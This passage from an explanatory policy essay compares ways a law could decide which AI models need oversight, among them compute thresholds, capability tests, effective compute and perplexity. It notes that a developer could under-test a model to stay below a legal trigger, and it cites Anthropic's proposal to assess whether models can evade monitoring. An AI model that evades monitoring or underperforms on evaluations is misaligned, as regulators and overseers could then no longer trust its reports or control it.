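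Size alone would also cover a large company that only makes recommendation software, so the proposal adds a capability requirement. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a measure that similarly combines size and capability, with a new commission defining the capability threshold. The commission would then face the problem of measuring capability, which the financial tests had avoided.

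A financial test works better for deciding which companies must write a safety framework than for deciding which models need testing. Legislators could also extend a frontier developer's duties to all its general-purpose models, or at least to those that match its best model. This would cover Anthropic's efficient models without a new measurement of their compute, but it still wouldn't cover a company that had never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

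California may soon depend less on the training-compute threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. If the state adopted them, it would have to write those standards or find another body able to do so.

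**Capability tests.** The most direct approach is to test what a model can do, as in the earlier example of volunteers doing a laboratory task. The Frontier Model Forum also describes this type of test. With 100 people in each group, the rise of nine percentage points had a plausible range of about zero to 19. Narrowing the range to two points either side would take about 2,600 volunteers in each group, and even then the company couldn't be confident that the model was below a ten-point trigger. By comparison, an estimate of compute accurate to within 30% costs almost nothing.

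Automated tests are cheaper, but they become less useful for telling models apart as scores rise. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Companies have since stopped reporting their MMLU scores, which can't legitimately go much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A law written in 2023 to cover models scoring above 85% would have singled out the best model of the time, but it would probably now cover many ordinary ones.

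A developer that wants to stay below a legal trigger also has a reason to test badly. It could allow the hacking model one attempt and report a 1% success rate, while a determined user could make 300 attempts and almost certainly succeed. A standard would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools available and how hard the tester must try. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in early 2025 that rules based on capabilities need accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill the role expected of them.

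Another option is to use effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same result with the methods of a reference year. If a company used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and its methods were six times as efficient as those of the reference year, its effective compute would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold. If they were only three times as efficient, it would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold.

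If regulators used effective compute, which multiplies raw compute by a factor for algorithmic efficiency, people would still dispute what to count and would also dispute the factor. A regulator could use the industry average, but that would understate the effective compute of the most efficient developers, who are the ones a fixed threshold misses. To work out each company's own factor, someone would have to compare its model with older ones on agreed tests, and anyone who could do that reliably could use the test results instead of compute to decide which models need oversight.

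OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies use perplexity to help pace their progress. Companies would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and each would cross a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These commitments would be voluntary, but a law could also use perplexity as a trigger for oversight.

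Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text, and lower is better. It is *e* raised to the pretraining loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually appears next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance has a loss of ln 8, or about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8.

Perplexity improves with better algorithms as well as with more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who for this reason considered it much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right metric.

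It would need a strict standard, though. Two models that predict a passage equally well can have different perplexities if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. If the total loss is 2,080 for both, a model that uses 1,000 tokens has a loss per token of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, while one that uses 1,300 has a loss per token of 1.6 and a perplexity of about 5. A standard could solve this by measuring loss per character. It would also have to specify a test text and keep it secret, since a developer could train on a published one. At present each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their levels, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

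Kaplan's main objection, which even a perfect standard would not resolve, is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit that stopped GPT-4.5 could therefore have allowed o3, the more capable model. Companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game.

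Perplexity can also change without an equal change in capability. Radar Digital reports that METR estimated the prediction loss of OpenAI's models had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, but measured gains in capability didn't speed up as much. Researchers disagree about why.

Anthropic proposes combining three assessments instead: what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This comes closer to what regulators want to know, but it would take the most work to standardise. Even Anthropic's capability index can't be compared directly with the public Epoch AI index it is based on, because Anthropic added many tests of its own, according to the online profile *Epoch AI*. A company could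 measure AI's share of the research by lines of code, hours saved or decisions made without a person, and get very different figures for the same laboratory.
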